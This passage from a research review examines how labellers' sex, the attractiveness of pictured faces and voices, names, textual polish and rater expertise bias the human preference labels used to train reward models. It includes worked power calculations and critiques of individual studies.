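Self-ratings are a poor measure of looks, so a study of labellers would need standardised photographs of them, rated by a panel of men and women who haven't seen the labels. The researchers would also have to record age, because it affects both how attractive a panel finds someone and, as Petrova and colleagues found, which models people prefer. If rivalry explains the same-sex penalty, they would have to record sexual orientation too.

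The labellers should all judge the same pairs of replies, chosen by the researchers. Otherwise attractive and plain labellers might ask about different things, as men and women did in PRISM. The replies in a pair should be equally good but differ in a feature, such as warmth or flattery, to which attractive and plain labellers might respond differently. In some pairs, each reply should also come with a face. If the labellers' looks affected their choices only when a face was present, that would support the idea that the effects found in hiring depend on seeing a person.

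The study should collect both scores and pairwise choices, because attractive labellers might be stricter overall, as Montoya's better-looking students were, without choosing differently.

It would also need a fairly large sample. Suppose that attractive labellers choose the warmer of two equally good replies 52.5% of the time and plain labellers 47.5%, which corresponds to *b* = 0.1 in the earlier formula. If each labeller judges 20 pairs, and choices by the same labeller correlate with each other at 0.05, the study would need about 150 labellers in each group, or 300 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the effect of looks in men and in women, it would need four times as many, or about 1,200 in total.

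Researchers might be able to build on existing labels. PRISM-X reached hundreds of labellers again after two years and linked their new answers to their old ones. A similar project could ask labellers for photographs, have a panel rate them and then delete them to protect privacy. However, the people willing to send a photograph might not be typical. If people who consider themselves unattractive were more likely to refuse, the sample would contain too few of the kind of rater who showed the strongest same-sex penalty in Agthe's experiments.

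## Faces, voices, names and polish in model outputs

Models generate pictures of people and synthetic speech, and they write about people who have names and pronouns. Labellers might respond to any of these as raters respond to looks, and perhaps to the style of a plain text reply, which has no face. Pictures are the closest match to the experiments on people, because the labeller sees a face, and style is the loosest.

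### Generated pictures of people

Developers of image generators also collect preference labels, by asking people to choose between pictures or rank them. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether the pictured person's looks affect these labels. They had 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces, some by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Participants then scored every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

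The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that neither face could rank higher by being more realistic. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were judging aesthetic preference (*p* = .0006) or image quality (*p* = .0018). The tendency was stronger for aesthetic preference, but this difference is less certain than the tendency itself (one-sided *p* = .028, or about .056 in the usual two-sided test).

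The ranking by image quality is a clearer sign of a shared bias than the ranking by liking, because people may reasonably like a picture more for its better-looking face, but that is no reason to rate its image quality higher. There are two other possible explanations. Participants scored attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so ranking a picture highly may have made the face seem more attractive, much as liking a teacher made his appearance seem more appealing in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. The more attractive celebrities may also have had better lighting or make-up. Showing the same photograph with and without a beauty filter, as Gulati and colleagues did, would largely control for those differences.

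The bias may be large enough to affect public leaderboards, which rank image generators by Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess. Mannering and colleagues treated their participants' choices as contests between real and generated faces. When the generated faces were more attractive by 34 points out of 100, they rated 124 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive by 10 points, they rated 12 Elo points higher. If every point of attractiveness has the same effect, these results imply that each adds about 3 Elo points and that being real gives no advantage. Participants may have seen little difference in realism and chosen based on attractiveness.

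The researchers then looked for the same bias in reward models for images. They edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features, such as hair colour, face shape and attractiveness, and measured how the reward models' scores changed. In four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68. As controls, the researchers used two scoring models that were not trained on preference data. Attractiveness was not among the top five features for either, which suggests that the bias came from the labels.

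ImageReward was the exception, with a correlation of 0.30. Its labellers had to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well a picture matched the prompt, and they scored the pictures before ranking them. These instructions may have reduced the bias, although the reward models also differ in other ways.

Training on these scores can change the pictures that users get. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator produced faces that averaged 0.15 on an automated attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. To raise the score from one of the reward models, the researchers then adjusted the random noise from which the generator starts each picture. The average attractiveness score rose to 0.87, although the prompt had not changed.

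None of this shows whether the raters' sex matters, because the main analysis pooled men and women. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimised pictures for a reward model called PickScore. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. A male audience might explain the difference, but PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous visitors to a website, so their sex is unknown. The paper also lists other possible sources of bias in reward models, including the generators, the prompts and the design of the reward model itself.

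Beauty also seems to matter a lot in pictures of other things. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated pictures. Their overall preference correlated highly with aesthetic quality, but not strongly with whether the picture contained the requested objects. A labeller asked only which picture is better could therefore easily reward an attractive face.

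Mannering and colleagues also tested a correction that adjusts each score in proportion to the predicted attractiveness of the face. For one reward model and one generator, it reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. In the earlier formula, a reward model trained on an unbalanced panel learns the shared bias *c* plus part of the interaction *b*. Unlike balancing the panel, the correction can remove both, and it doesn't require knowing how much came from each. But it also removes credit for anything correlated with attractiveness, such as good lighting, and it would be wrong for prompts that ask for a beautiful or a plain face.

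### Models as judges of faces

A developer who replaces human labellers with a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, needs to know whose taste the model reproduces. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* compared versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok with 2,513 people who had scored the same 102 faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7. People gave the faces an average of 3.02, while the models' averages ranged from 4.41 for GPT to 5.21 for Grok.

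This overrating is a form of leniency, so it would cancel out if a model compared two faces. The model's ranking of the faces would still affect the result, and the models' rankings resembled people's. The average rank correlation between a model and an individual person was 0.43 to 0.46 for three of the models and 0.33 for Grok, compared with 0.35 between two people. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the researchers averaged each model's scores over several runs, which removed noise that remained in the single human scores.

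The models' agreement with human raters hardly varied between groups. When the researchers divided raters by age, sex and sexual preference, the models' combined ranking agreed most with women aged 17 to 22 who were attracted to both sexes (0.49) and least with men aged 23 to 30 who were attracted to men (0.40), a group of only 40 people. Agreement in rank order was slightly higher with women than with men, but agreement on a measure that also counts differences in level was slightly higher with men.

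The mix of faces could explain these small differences. People scored male faces 0.65 points lower than female faces, while the models scored them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. So anyone who strongly prefers the faces of one sex will rank a mixed set differently from the models, even if their rankings within each sex match the models'.

The models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.69 to 0.86, so using several models as judges might not add much variety. The study is a preprint from a company that sells beauty advice, and it measured judgments of attractiveness rather than a halo effect, in which attractiveness influences other judgments. But *Judging Books by Their Cover*, Gulati's doctoral thesis, reports that seven open multimodal models used attractiveness as a cue in other decisions. It also reports that faces generated from positive descriptions were more likely to be attractive.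 So when labellers compare pictures of, say, a trustworthy person, looks may be mixed up with how well each picture fits the prompt.

### Voices

A voice can be attractive much as a face can, and models increasingly speak their replies. In *Who Finds This Voice Attractive?* (Suda, Watanabe and Takamichi, 2024), 885 people each listened to 30 short clips from a pool of 1,800 and scored how much they liked each voice from 1 to 6, ignoring what the speaker said. The clips were Japanese speech from YouTube, taken from a collection of voices that other listeners had already described as attractive.

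Men gave female voices significantly higher scores than male ones. Women showed no significant difference between the two, and their scores were lower than men's overall and more widely spread. These results would have different effects on pairwise labels:

- Women's lower overall scores are a difference in leniency, so they would disappear.
- The wider spread of their scores would do little harm and may not even be real, because Suda and colleagues compared average scores for each clip, and averages based on fewer women than men contain more noise.
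- Men's preference for female voices would survive whenever one voice in a pair was male and the other female.

The last result would be a rater-by-target interaction if women lack the preference for female voices. Whether they do is uncertain, as it was for Kaplan's essay judges, because the researchers don't report a direct test of the difference between the sexes. If women's preference is exactly zero, *b* and *c* in the earlier formula are equal, and a balanced panel would still favour female voices, half as strongly as a panel of men.

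Men's and women's average scores for individual clips correlated strongly, so they mostly liked the same voices. The exceptions included a young man's acted speech, which women liked much more than men did, and a young girl's relaxed speech, which several men gave the highest score and several women the lowest. Pitch was important in these differences but didn't fully explain them, so matching two voices on the speaker's apparent sex wouldn't remove every difference between men's and women's preferences.

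In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a simpler pattern in about 39,000 listener ratings of speech quality. Many of the rated clips came from speech synthesis and voice conversion systems.

| Listeners | Male speakers | Female speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.925 | 3.065 | +0.140 |
| Women | 2.822 | 2.964 | +0.142 |

Male raters gave scores about 0.10 points higher than female raters did, whatever the speaker's sex, and both rated female speakers about 0.14 points higher than male speakers. Men were more lenient, but there was almost no interaction between the rater's sex and the speaker's. In pairwise labels, the difference in leniency would cancel out and only the advantage of female speakers would remain, whatever the panel's mix of men and women. That advantage may be a bias shared by both sexes, or the female clips may have sounded better, since the male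 and female clips were different recordings.

The gap between men's and women's scores also varied with quality, from 0.167 points for the worst clips to 0.030 for the best, so a fixed correction for leniency would not remove it. This is a minor problem for pairwise labels. Women's scores fell further than men's when quality was poor, which should make women slightly more consistent in choosing the better of two clips.

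Ren and colleagues also trained a model to predict each clip's average score. Its predictions were closer to men's scores than to women's, although more women than men had rated each clip. They conclude that average scores reflect male standards. But the predictions correlated almost equally with men's scores (0.806) and women's (0.802). The difference therefore seems to lie mainly in the level and spread of the scores, which matters much less when a model is only used to pick the better of two clips.

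The two voice studies may disagree because Suda and colleagues asked how much people liked a voice, while the listeners in Ren and colleagues' data judged how good the speech sounded. The face-ranking experiment somewhat supports this explanation, because looks seemed to matter more when people ranked by preference than by quality. Testing the explanation would require the same listeners to answer both questions about the same clips.

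### Names and pronouns

When a model writes about a person, a name or pronoun may be all that reveals the person's sex. In Goldberg's experiment, women rated the same writing higher under a man's name, which suggests that such a cue can be enough to change a rating. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, using short descriptions of six employees at an AI start-up. Two were meant to be likeable, two mixed and two unlikeable. A second version changed only the employees' sexes, so Dominic became Dominique and "he" became "she".

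The researchers randomly assigned 97 people to the original version and 101 to the swapped one. Participants rated each employee on five statements about social appeal, such as how easy the person would be to get along with. Averaging the five ratings gave each employee a score from 1 to 7.

| Profiles | Original version | Swapped version |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 5.69 | 5.57 |
| Mixed | 4.53 | 4.31 |
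| Unlikeable | 2.72 | 2.79 |

The versions did not differ significantly overall (*p* = .290), and the difference between them did not vary significantly with how likeable the employee was (*p* = .194). The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a difference as small as the usual one between men's and women's ratings of text.

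A more serious limitation of the design is that each version contained both men and women, apparently three of each. If raters gave every woman 0.3 extra points, the average would rise by 0.15 in both the original and swapped versions, and comparing them would not reveal the preference. The result is therefore poor evidence that raters had no general preference for one sex. A more informative analysis would have subtracted the male version's rating from the female version's for each profile, then averaged the six differences. The survey data are available, so other researchers could do this.

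Fourteen language models rated the same profiles, again with no significant difference between versions. The models, but not the human participants, were also given a better test that changed only the pronoun used for an employee called Alex Wilson. The average scores were 5.39 for "he", 5.28 for "she" and 5.32 for "they", with no significant difference (*p* = .238).

Mahmud and colleagues don't report whether men and women responded differently to the swap. If men preferred the female versions and women the male ones, a mixed group of raters could show no effect. Participants also saw only one version of each profile, whereas a labeller might compare two stories whose main characters differ in sex. Seeing both together could make the difference more noticeable, which might strengthen a preference or lead people to suppress it.

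### Polish in text

Most labellers compare replies that involve no face, voice or named person. The closest equivalent to good looks may be polish, such as neat lists, technical vocabulary, a flattering tone or length. Readers notice these at once, but checking whether a reply is right takes effort. Polish could therefore create a halo effect if readers took it as a sign of accuracy or expertise.

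Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, structure (meaning lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite a reply to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result without the exaggeration. Both replies in a pair had therefore been rewritten, and ideally they differed only in the feature being tested. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which reply was better.

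The researchers compared these judgments with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Overall, the models favoured the exaggerated reply in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. People slightly disliked the five features on average, with a mean correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices. A strong reward model tended to favour the features, with a mean correlation of +0.36.

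In the reward models' training data, when only one of two replies was structured with lists, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. Of the reward models' preferences, the one for structure best matched the human judgments in the experiment. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the human majority more than half the time.

A reward model can favour a feature more often than people do without exaggerating their preference for it. People's choices vary, but a reward model gives each reply a fixed score, and the higher score always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a human preference of 65.5% corresponds to a score gap of 0.64. If two replies differed only in structure, a reward model that had learned this gap exactly would favour the structured one every time. The reported rate of 89.5% for structured replies could therefore reflect a much weaker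 preference in the labels.

The same reasoning applies to biases from a panel's make-up. The reward model fitted to the earlier 80/20 panel scored one of two equally good replies only 0.30 points higher than the other, but a developer who generated both and kept the higher-scoring one would keep the same reply every time.

A reward model could acquire something like a halo effect for jargon even if people don't have one. In the training data, labellers chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In the controlled pairs, where jargon was added without extra knowledge, people liked the replies with jargon less. Technical terms may often accompany real expertise in ordinary replies, so a reward model could learn to reward the terms instead of the expertise. Length may work similarly. PRISM-X's participants preferred longer replies, which may have contained more information,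 while Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened their replies with redundant phrases.

For human raters, polish is only partly like good looks. Unlike an author's photograph, a list can make a reply easier to use, so preferring it may be a sound judgment of quality. The experiment also recorded only which reply people preferred, so it didn't test for a halo effect, in which polish raises people's opinion of something else, such as accuracy. Testing for that would require people to judge the accuracy of the same facts with and without polish.

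The majority votes in this experiment can't show whether men and women differ in how much they like flattery or lists. People chose the sycophantic reply about half the time, which could mean that most were indifferent or that some groups liked flattery and others disliked it. With 300 judgments per feature, split equally between men and women, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 16 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 1,600 men and 1,600 women, each judging one pair.

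## Whether expert raters show the same pattern

Most of the raters discussed so far were students or people recruited online. Expert raters have professional experience with the kind of judgment they are asked to make, such as recruiters who rate résumés or psychiatrists who rate advice to a distressed person. Developers who pay specialists to label model outputs expect this experience to improve the labels.

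Expertise could weaken this pattern in several ways, and each needs its own evidence. Experts may be less biased on average, which means a smaller *c* in the earlier formula. Male and female experts may respond alike to an irrelevant feature, which means a *b* near zero for rater sex. Or experts may agree with one another more. Researchers have repeatedly tested average bias in hiring and found that professionals have it too, though perhaps less than students. Comparisons of agreement about model outputs have given mixed results. Only one known study directly compares how applicants' looks affect male and female professionals, and no known study makes a similar comparison between male and female expert labellers.

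Raters can agree more because they share a bias, so high agreement is not evidence of low bias. Suppose the quality of the targets has a variance of 1 and each rater adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.50. If an irrelevant feature also shifts both raters' scores in the same way, adding another 1 to the variance of each rater's scores, the correlation rises to 2/3, or 0.67. On a panel of women only, a bias that differs by rater sex would raise agreement in the same way, because all the raters would share it.

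### Recruiters and managers reading résumés

Dipboye, Fromkin and Wiback (1975) had 30 college students and 30 professional interviewers rate invented résumés for a managerial job. The résumés varied in the applicant's sex, looks and academic record. Students gave higher ratings than interviewers, but both groups preferred men to women and attractive applicants to unattractive ones. Academic record influenced the ratings most.

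The raters also ranked the résumés, which removes differences in leniency between raters, and they still preferred men and attractive applicants. A closer analysis of the rankings suggested that sex and attractiveness mattered more than the main statistical test had indicated. These traits may have determined the order among applicants with equally good records.

With 30 raters in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in bias between students and interviewers. If the two groups' halo effects had differed by half a standard deviation, a test at the 5% level would have detected the difference only about half the time.

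*The Effects of Physical Attractiveness on Job-Related Outcomes* (Hosoda, Stone-Romero and Coats, 2003) combined 62 effect sizes from 27 articles, all from experiments that varied the looks of a job applicant or employee. The average advantage for attractive people was *d* = 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.41. It was 0.40 among student raters and 0.31 among professionals, but Hosoda and colleagues concluded that professionals were as susceptible as students.

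That conclusion is slightly too strong. The test of the difference gave Q = 3.88, which the paper reports as *p* > .05. With two groups the threshold is 3.84, so the difference would be just significant (*p* = .049). But the researchers also had a category for experiments that used both kinds of rater, and if the test included it, *p* would be about .14. Professionals clearly show a halo effect, and it may well be about a fifth smaller than the students'.

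Experience may not be the reason for any difference between students and professionals. All the experiments with students were in laboratories and all those with professionals were in the field, so the review can't separate the effect of the type of rater from that of the setting. Even the field experiments used imaginary applicants, and the professionals knew that nobody would get a job.

The design of the experiments may matter more than the raters' profession. The halo was 0.40 when each rater judged several people and 0.26 when each judged only one. Hosoda and colleagues think seeing attractive and plain people in succession makes the difference in looks more noticeable. If so, labellers who compare two pictures side by side might show a stronger halo than labellers who score one at a time. But part of the gap may come from how the effect was calculated. When the same raters judged both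 kinds of target, the researchers divided the effect by the standard deviation of each rater's difference scores, which is often smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. If raters' scores for attractive and plain people correlated at about 0.8, this alone would produce the whole gap.

*Gender and Attractiveness Biases in Hiring Decisions* (Marlowe, Schneider and Nelson, 1996) compared professionals with one another instead of with students. Each of 112 managers judged four candidates for a job at a financial institution: a man and a woman who were highly attractive, and a man and a woman whose looks were slightly below average. The candidates' records were equivalent, so any consistent preference came from the photographs. The managers rated and ranked the candidates on suitability for hiring and likely progress in the company, and both measures showed a bias towards attractive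 candidates and a bias related to sex.

These biases were generally smaller among the most experienced managers, but the less attractive woman was routinely at a disadvantage, however experienced the manager was. Experience may therefore reduce some biases but barely affect the bias against less attractive women.

The comparison doesn't prove that experience taught managers to ignore looks. The most experienced managers were presumably older, and so perhaps less likely to see young candidates as partners or rivals. Managers swayed by looks might also be less likely to stay in the job. Or experienced managers might have guessed sooner why four similar candidates came with such different photographs.

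Some researchers argue that good looks harm women who apply for jobs seen as masculine, because attractive women seem more feminine and so less suited to the work. Hosoda and colleagues found no sign of this. The average halo lay between 0.30 and 0.45 for every combination of the applicant's sex and the type of job. *Revisiting the beauty is beastly effect* reports two later experiments on corporate jobs, which supported the claim in a general population sample but only partly among human resources professionals. This would fit with experts being less biased, though the difference between the samples may be due to chance.

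### Real employers and the jealousy explanation

*Are good-looking people more employable?* reports a field experiment in which employers believed the applicants were real. Ruffle and Shtudiner sent 5,312 CVs to Israeli employers in pairs, one with a photograph and one without. The table shows the share of CVs that led to an interview invitation.

| Photograph | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 19.7% | 12.8% |
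| None | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| Plain | 9.2% | 13.6% |

Attractive men received more than twice as many invitations as plain men. Attractive women did not do significantly better or worse than plain women (*p* = .69). Both groups of women did significantly worse than women who sent no photograph.

The researchers' explanation changed as they gathered more evidence. In a 2010 draft, they named female jealousy as a primary reason. In the 2011 draft, they added a second reason, that employers think badly of women who attach photographs. In the abstract of the published paper, they call jealousy and envy "likely reasons".

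A telephone survey of 51 firms supports the second reason. Ruffle and Shtudiner asked what attaching a photograph suggests about a man, and 43% of respondents said something positive and 16% something negative. For a woman, 12% were positive and 34% negative, with comments such as "not serious". These negative views came mostly from employment agencies, where 14 of 25 respondents held them, compared with 4 of 26 at companies recruiting for themselves. This is consistent with the agencies inviting fewer women who attached photographs, whatever the women looked like.

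At companies, attractive women were invited to interviews 9.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for plain women and for women without a photograph. At agencies, the figures were 13.9% for attractive women and 13.1% for plain women. The jealousy explanation is based on this contrast.

The evidence for the jealousy explanation comes from small numbers. Companies placed only about a quarter of the advertisements, so roughly 165 company advertisements received an attractive woman's CV. The 9.2% invitation rate for these CVs means about 15 invitations, compared with about 25 for plain women, a difference with a *p*-value of .10. For the jealousy explanation to hold, this difference must also be larger at companies than at agencies. It was about 6.6 percentage points larger, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +15 points if we treat the invitations as independent.

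At agencies, attractive men had an advantage of 7.3 points over men without a photograph. At companies, the advantage was smaller and not significant. This is a further problem for the idea that female screeners imagine working with the applicant, because they should then favour attractive men most when recruiting for their own company.

Women probably did most of the screening. They made 93% of the calls and emails inviting applicants to interviews, and the person who screened CVs was a woman at 24 of the 25 agencies surveyed and 22 of the 26 companies. This leaves no comparable group of male screeners to test the explanation against.

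Ruffle and Shtudiner nevertheless recommend hiring committees of both sexes. In support they cite two studies of expert raters, neither of which concerned looks. Broder found that female reviewers at the US National Science Foundation rated women's research proposals lower than male reviewers did. Bagues and Esteve-Volart studied public examinations for the Spanish judiciary, which assigned candidates to committees at random. Women were less likely to pass when their committee had a relatively high share of women. These results suggest that even experienced professionals' judgments can depend on the combination of the rater's sex and the target's. The Spanish result is stronger because random assignment makes it unlikely that weaker female candidates faced committees with more women.

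### Men and women in accounting firms

In *Beauty is in the eye of the employer*, Shapir and Shtudiner (2022) ran the comparison that the field experiment lacked. Their raters were 298 accountants and human resources staff at Israeli accounting firms, 52% of them women. Each rater saw photographs of 15 men and 15 women, was told that all of them were applying for internships and met the requirements, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they would be to hire each person. A separate group of 809 accounting students had already rated the attractiveness of the 42 faces used in the study, also from 1 to 9.

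Each extra point of attractiveness raised a candidate's hiring score by about 0.6 points. The increase was 0.55 points for male raters and 0.74 for female raters, a significant difference of 0.185 (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.34). Women therefore gave looks more weight than men did, the opposite of the result in Kaplan's first essay experiment.

Shapir and Shtudiner also analysed male and female raters separately and compared the two most attractive faces of each sex with the two least attractive. The figures below, calculated from their results, are the points gained by the better-looking candidate.

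| Raters and candidates | Per extra point of attractiveness | Most attractive compared with least attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Men judging women | 0.49 | 2.46 |
| Men judging men | 0.54 | 1.64 |
| Women judging women | 0.61 | 2.74 |
| Women judging men | 0.76 | 2.54 |

All the figures are positive, so these professionals showed no same-sex penalty. Women rewarded attractive women at least as much as men did. Among the accounting students, too, the link between attractiveness and each of the six good professional qualities the researchers asked about was strongest when women judged women.

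Shapir and Shtudiner still see some support for jealousy as an explanation, because female raters gave looks significantly less weight in women than in men, while male raters showed no significant difference. This inference is as weak as the one from Kaplan's essay judges, because female and male raters did not differ significantly from each other. The weight given to looks in women relative to men was 0.10 points lower among female raters than among male raters, with a standard error of about 0.09.

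In the comparison of extreme faces, raters gave the attractive candidate an average of 0.31 points more when the candidate was of the opposite sex than when the candidate was of their own, with an interval from about −0.25 to 0.87. Among the German students in the hiring study by Agthe and colleagues, the difference was about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, equivalent to 2.0 on a nine-point scale. An effect that large is therefore very unlikely among these professionals.

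That doesn't show that experience removed the pattern. Shapir and Shtudiner didn't ask students or other lay raters to make the same hiring decisions, and their experiment differed from Agthe's in other ways. The professionals may have ranked the candidates by looks because they judged 30 faces in a row with no other information. The researchers reply that this can't explain a difference between male and female raters. But it could if women relied more on appearance only when other information was missing, much as qualifications changed the difference between men's and women's choices of doctor.

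The slopes might also differ because women used more of the scale. According to the fitted equation, women scored the plainest candidate about 0.2 points lower than men did and the most attractive about 0.5 points higher. If that were the only reason, the difference in slopes would do little harm in pairwise labels. But women's scores should then also have depended more than men's on other features, and they depended slightly less on the candidate's apparent ethnic origin.

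In the same study, the slope was 0.55 for senior staff and 0.63 for junior staff. Marlowe's results would predict a lower slope for more experienced staff, but the difference was not significant. Human resources staff and accountants both had slopes of about 0.59. The interval for the difference between them is about −0.20 to 0.19, so a professional background in recruitment might reduce the influence of looks by as much as a third or not at all.

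### Confident wording and factual errors

The closest parallel in text is whether polish changes how people judge something else, such as accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models, now several generations old, hidden instructions to reply either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then marked whether each reply contained particular kinds of error.

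Changing a model's tone can also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their annotations to estimate the true rate. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors and places where a reply misrepresented the information in the request. The crowdworkers' estimate for one of these types of error was 5.3 percentage points below the researchers' when replies were cautious and 22.3 points below when replies were assertive. Their estimate for the other was 7.9 points below for cautious replies and 16.9 points below for assertive ones.

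Crowdworkers also thought that cautious replies contained more factual errors than replies written with no instruction about tone, although the researchers' own checks found fewer errors in the cautious replies. This is a halo effect in text, because the tone changed what people believed about the facts. Bharadwaj's experiment showed only which reply people preferred.

Technical language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly changed with the complexity of a reply, while the researchers found fewer errors in complex replies. A bad overall impression did seem to affect how crowdworkers judged facts. When they saw a reply paired with a request it wasn't written for, they rated it less factual as well as less relevant, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request.

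Hosking and colleagues wrote the "expert" annotations themselves, though they weren't specialists in the many subjects that the replies covered. They took more trouble over each example than the crowdworkers did, so the comparison is better evidence about care than about expertise. Crowdworkers might have found as many errors if they'd had the same time to check each claim, and even a specialist might have missed them in a hurry. The researchers also knew what the experiment was about, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. They don't report results for men and women separately.

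### Specialists and lay raters on the same outputs

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowdworkers' and experts' scores for how well messages expressed empathy. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 features. The researchers suggest that people without training give a speaker credit for good intentions, while experts look for specific things in the message. The students in the 1975 résumé experiment were similarly more lenient than professional interviewers.

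The crowd's agreement with the experts was low, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Leniency explains part of the low kappa, because kappa falls when one group scores everything higher, even if both groups rank the messages the same way. The reported figures don't show how much of the disagreement was about which message was more empathic, the only part that would affect pairwise labels.

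In fiction, experts and lay readers disagreed about which text was better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with master's-level training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers made 10,920 pairwise judgments of passages by people and by language models. When the models worked only from instructions and material in the prompt, the trained readers favoured the human writing by a factor of six to eight. The other readers chose the models' passages for writing quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

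This is a rater-by-target interaction in which the rater's trait is training instead of sex, and pairwise comparison can't remove it. A developer who replaced general readers with trained ones would reverse the preference in the labels. Trained readers may have recognized that smooth prose was empty, or they may have learned the conventions of their courses and rewarded passages that followed them, so the result doesn't show that they are less susceptible to polish. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give both groups the same passages with and without a particular kind of polish, which no known study has done with specialists and lay raters.

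The trained readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar contrast for replies meant to give emotional support. Two experts and a larger group of lay raters scored each reply on three aspects, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The table shows agreement among experts and among lay raters in both studies. The figures for fiction are kappas. Those for emotional support are weighted kappas for the experts and intraclass correlations, which have a similar meaning, for the lay raters.

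| Judgment | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction: faithfulness to an author's style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fiction: writing quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Emotional support: Soothe | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Emotional support: Reframe | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Emotional support: Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Experts agreed with each other more than lay raters did in every row, but the evidence is weaker for some rows. The 95% interval for the experts' agreement on Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so their true agreement might be no better than the lay raters'. Agreement between two experts can also depend on which two are compared.

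Low agreement among lay raters is less of a problem if developers average many raters' scores. Under a standard formula for the reliability of averages, about 11 lay raters whose individual scores agree at 0.27 would give an average as reliable as the scores of one rater from a group that agrees at 0.80. But averaging can't remove a bias the lay raters share. In *What Users Cannot See*, the lay raters' averages agreed only moderately with the experts' averages, from 0.41 to 0.53. Noise left in the averages could explain some of the disagreement, as could a real difference in what the two groups look for.

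Specialists don't always agree well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to people seeking mental health help. Although they had similar training and held an extensive session beforehand to align their standards, their intraclass correlations ranged only from 0.087 to 0.295, about as low as the lay raters' in the emotional support study.

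The paper attributes the psychiatrists' low agreement to different professional views of what a good response is, and argues that further alignment wouldn't solve it. That may be right, but each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the researchers couldn't measure how often a psychiatrist would have disagreed with their own earlier judgment. Ordinary inconsistency may explain part of the disagreement. An intraclass correlation also falls when the responses are all of similar quality, because it compares differences between responses with disagreement between raters. The psychiatrists' low figures therefore don't prove that they were less consistent than the experts in the emotional support study, who judged different material.

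Expert panels are often too small to test for an effect of the rater's sex. Two or three experts can't show how men and women differ in general. Even with 28 trained readers, split evenly between the sexes, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the average man and the average woman only if that gap were very large, about 1.1 standard deviations.

Small panels also leave more of any such effect in the labels. In the earlier example of two equally good replies, with an interaction of *b* = 0.5 and no shared bias, a balanced panel splits its labels evenly, but a panel of three experts can't be balanced. With two experts of one sex and one of the other, one reply would get 54% of the labels. If a developer draws three experts at random from a pool with equal numbers of men and women, all three will be the same sex a quarter of the time, and one reply will then get 62%.

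## When a difference between raters is an error and when it is a view

If men and women choose different replies, a developer can treat the difference as an error and remove it, or as a difference of opinion and keep it. The right choice depends on what the labellers are there to do. It can't be settled statistically, because the interaction *b* has the same value either way.

### What labellers are for

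Coyne describes three accounts of the labellers' role. On the extension account, labellers apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. A label is right if the designers would have given it, and the designers may overrule any label they disagree with. On the evidence account, labellers tell the designers something they don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. On the authority account, labellers act as a small legislature. Their choices bind the designers, whether or not those choices are likely to be right, because the labellers are a random or representative sample of the public.

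Coyne finds all three in practice, though developers rarely say which they intend. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. When choosing labellers, they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which fits the evidence account. In jury learning, which Coyne places under the authority account, a model predicts each labeller's judgment separately, and the developer chooses which groups decide and in what proportions.

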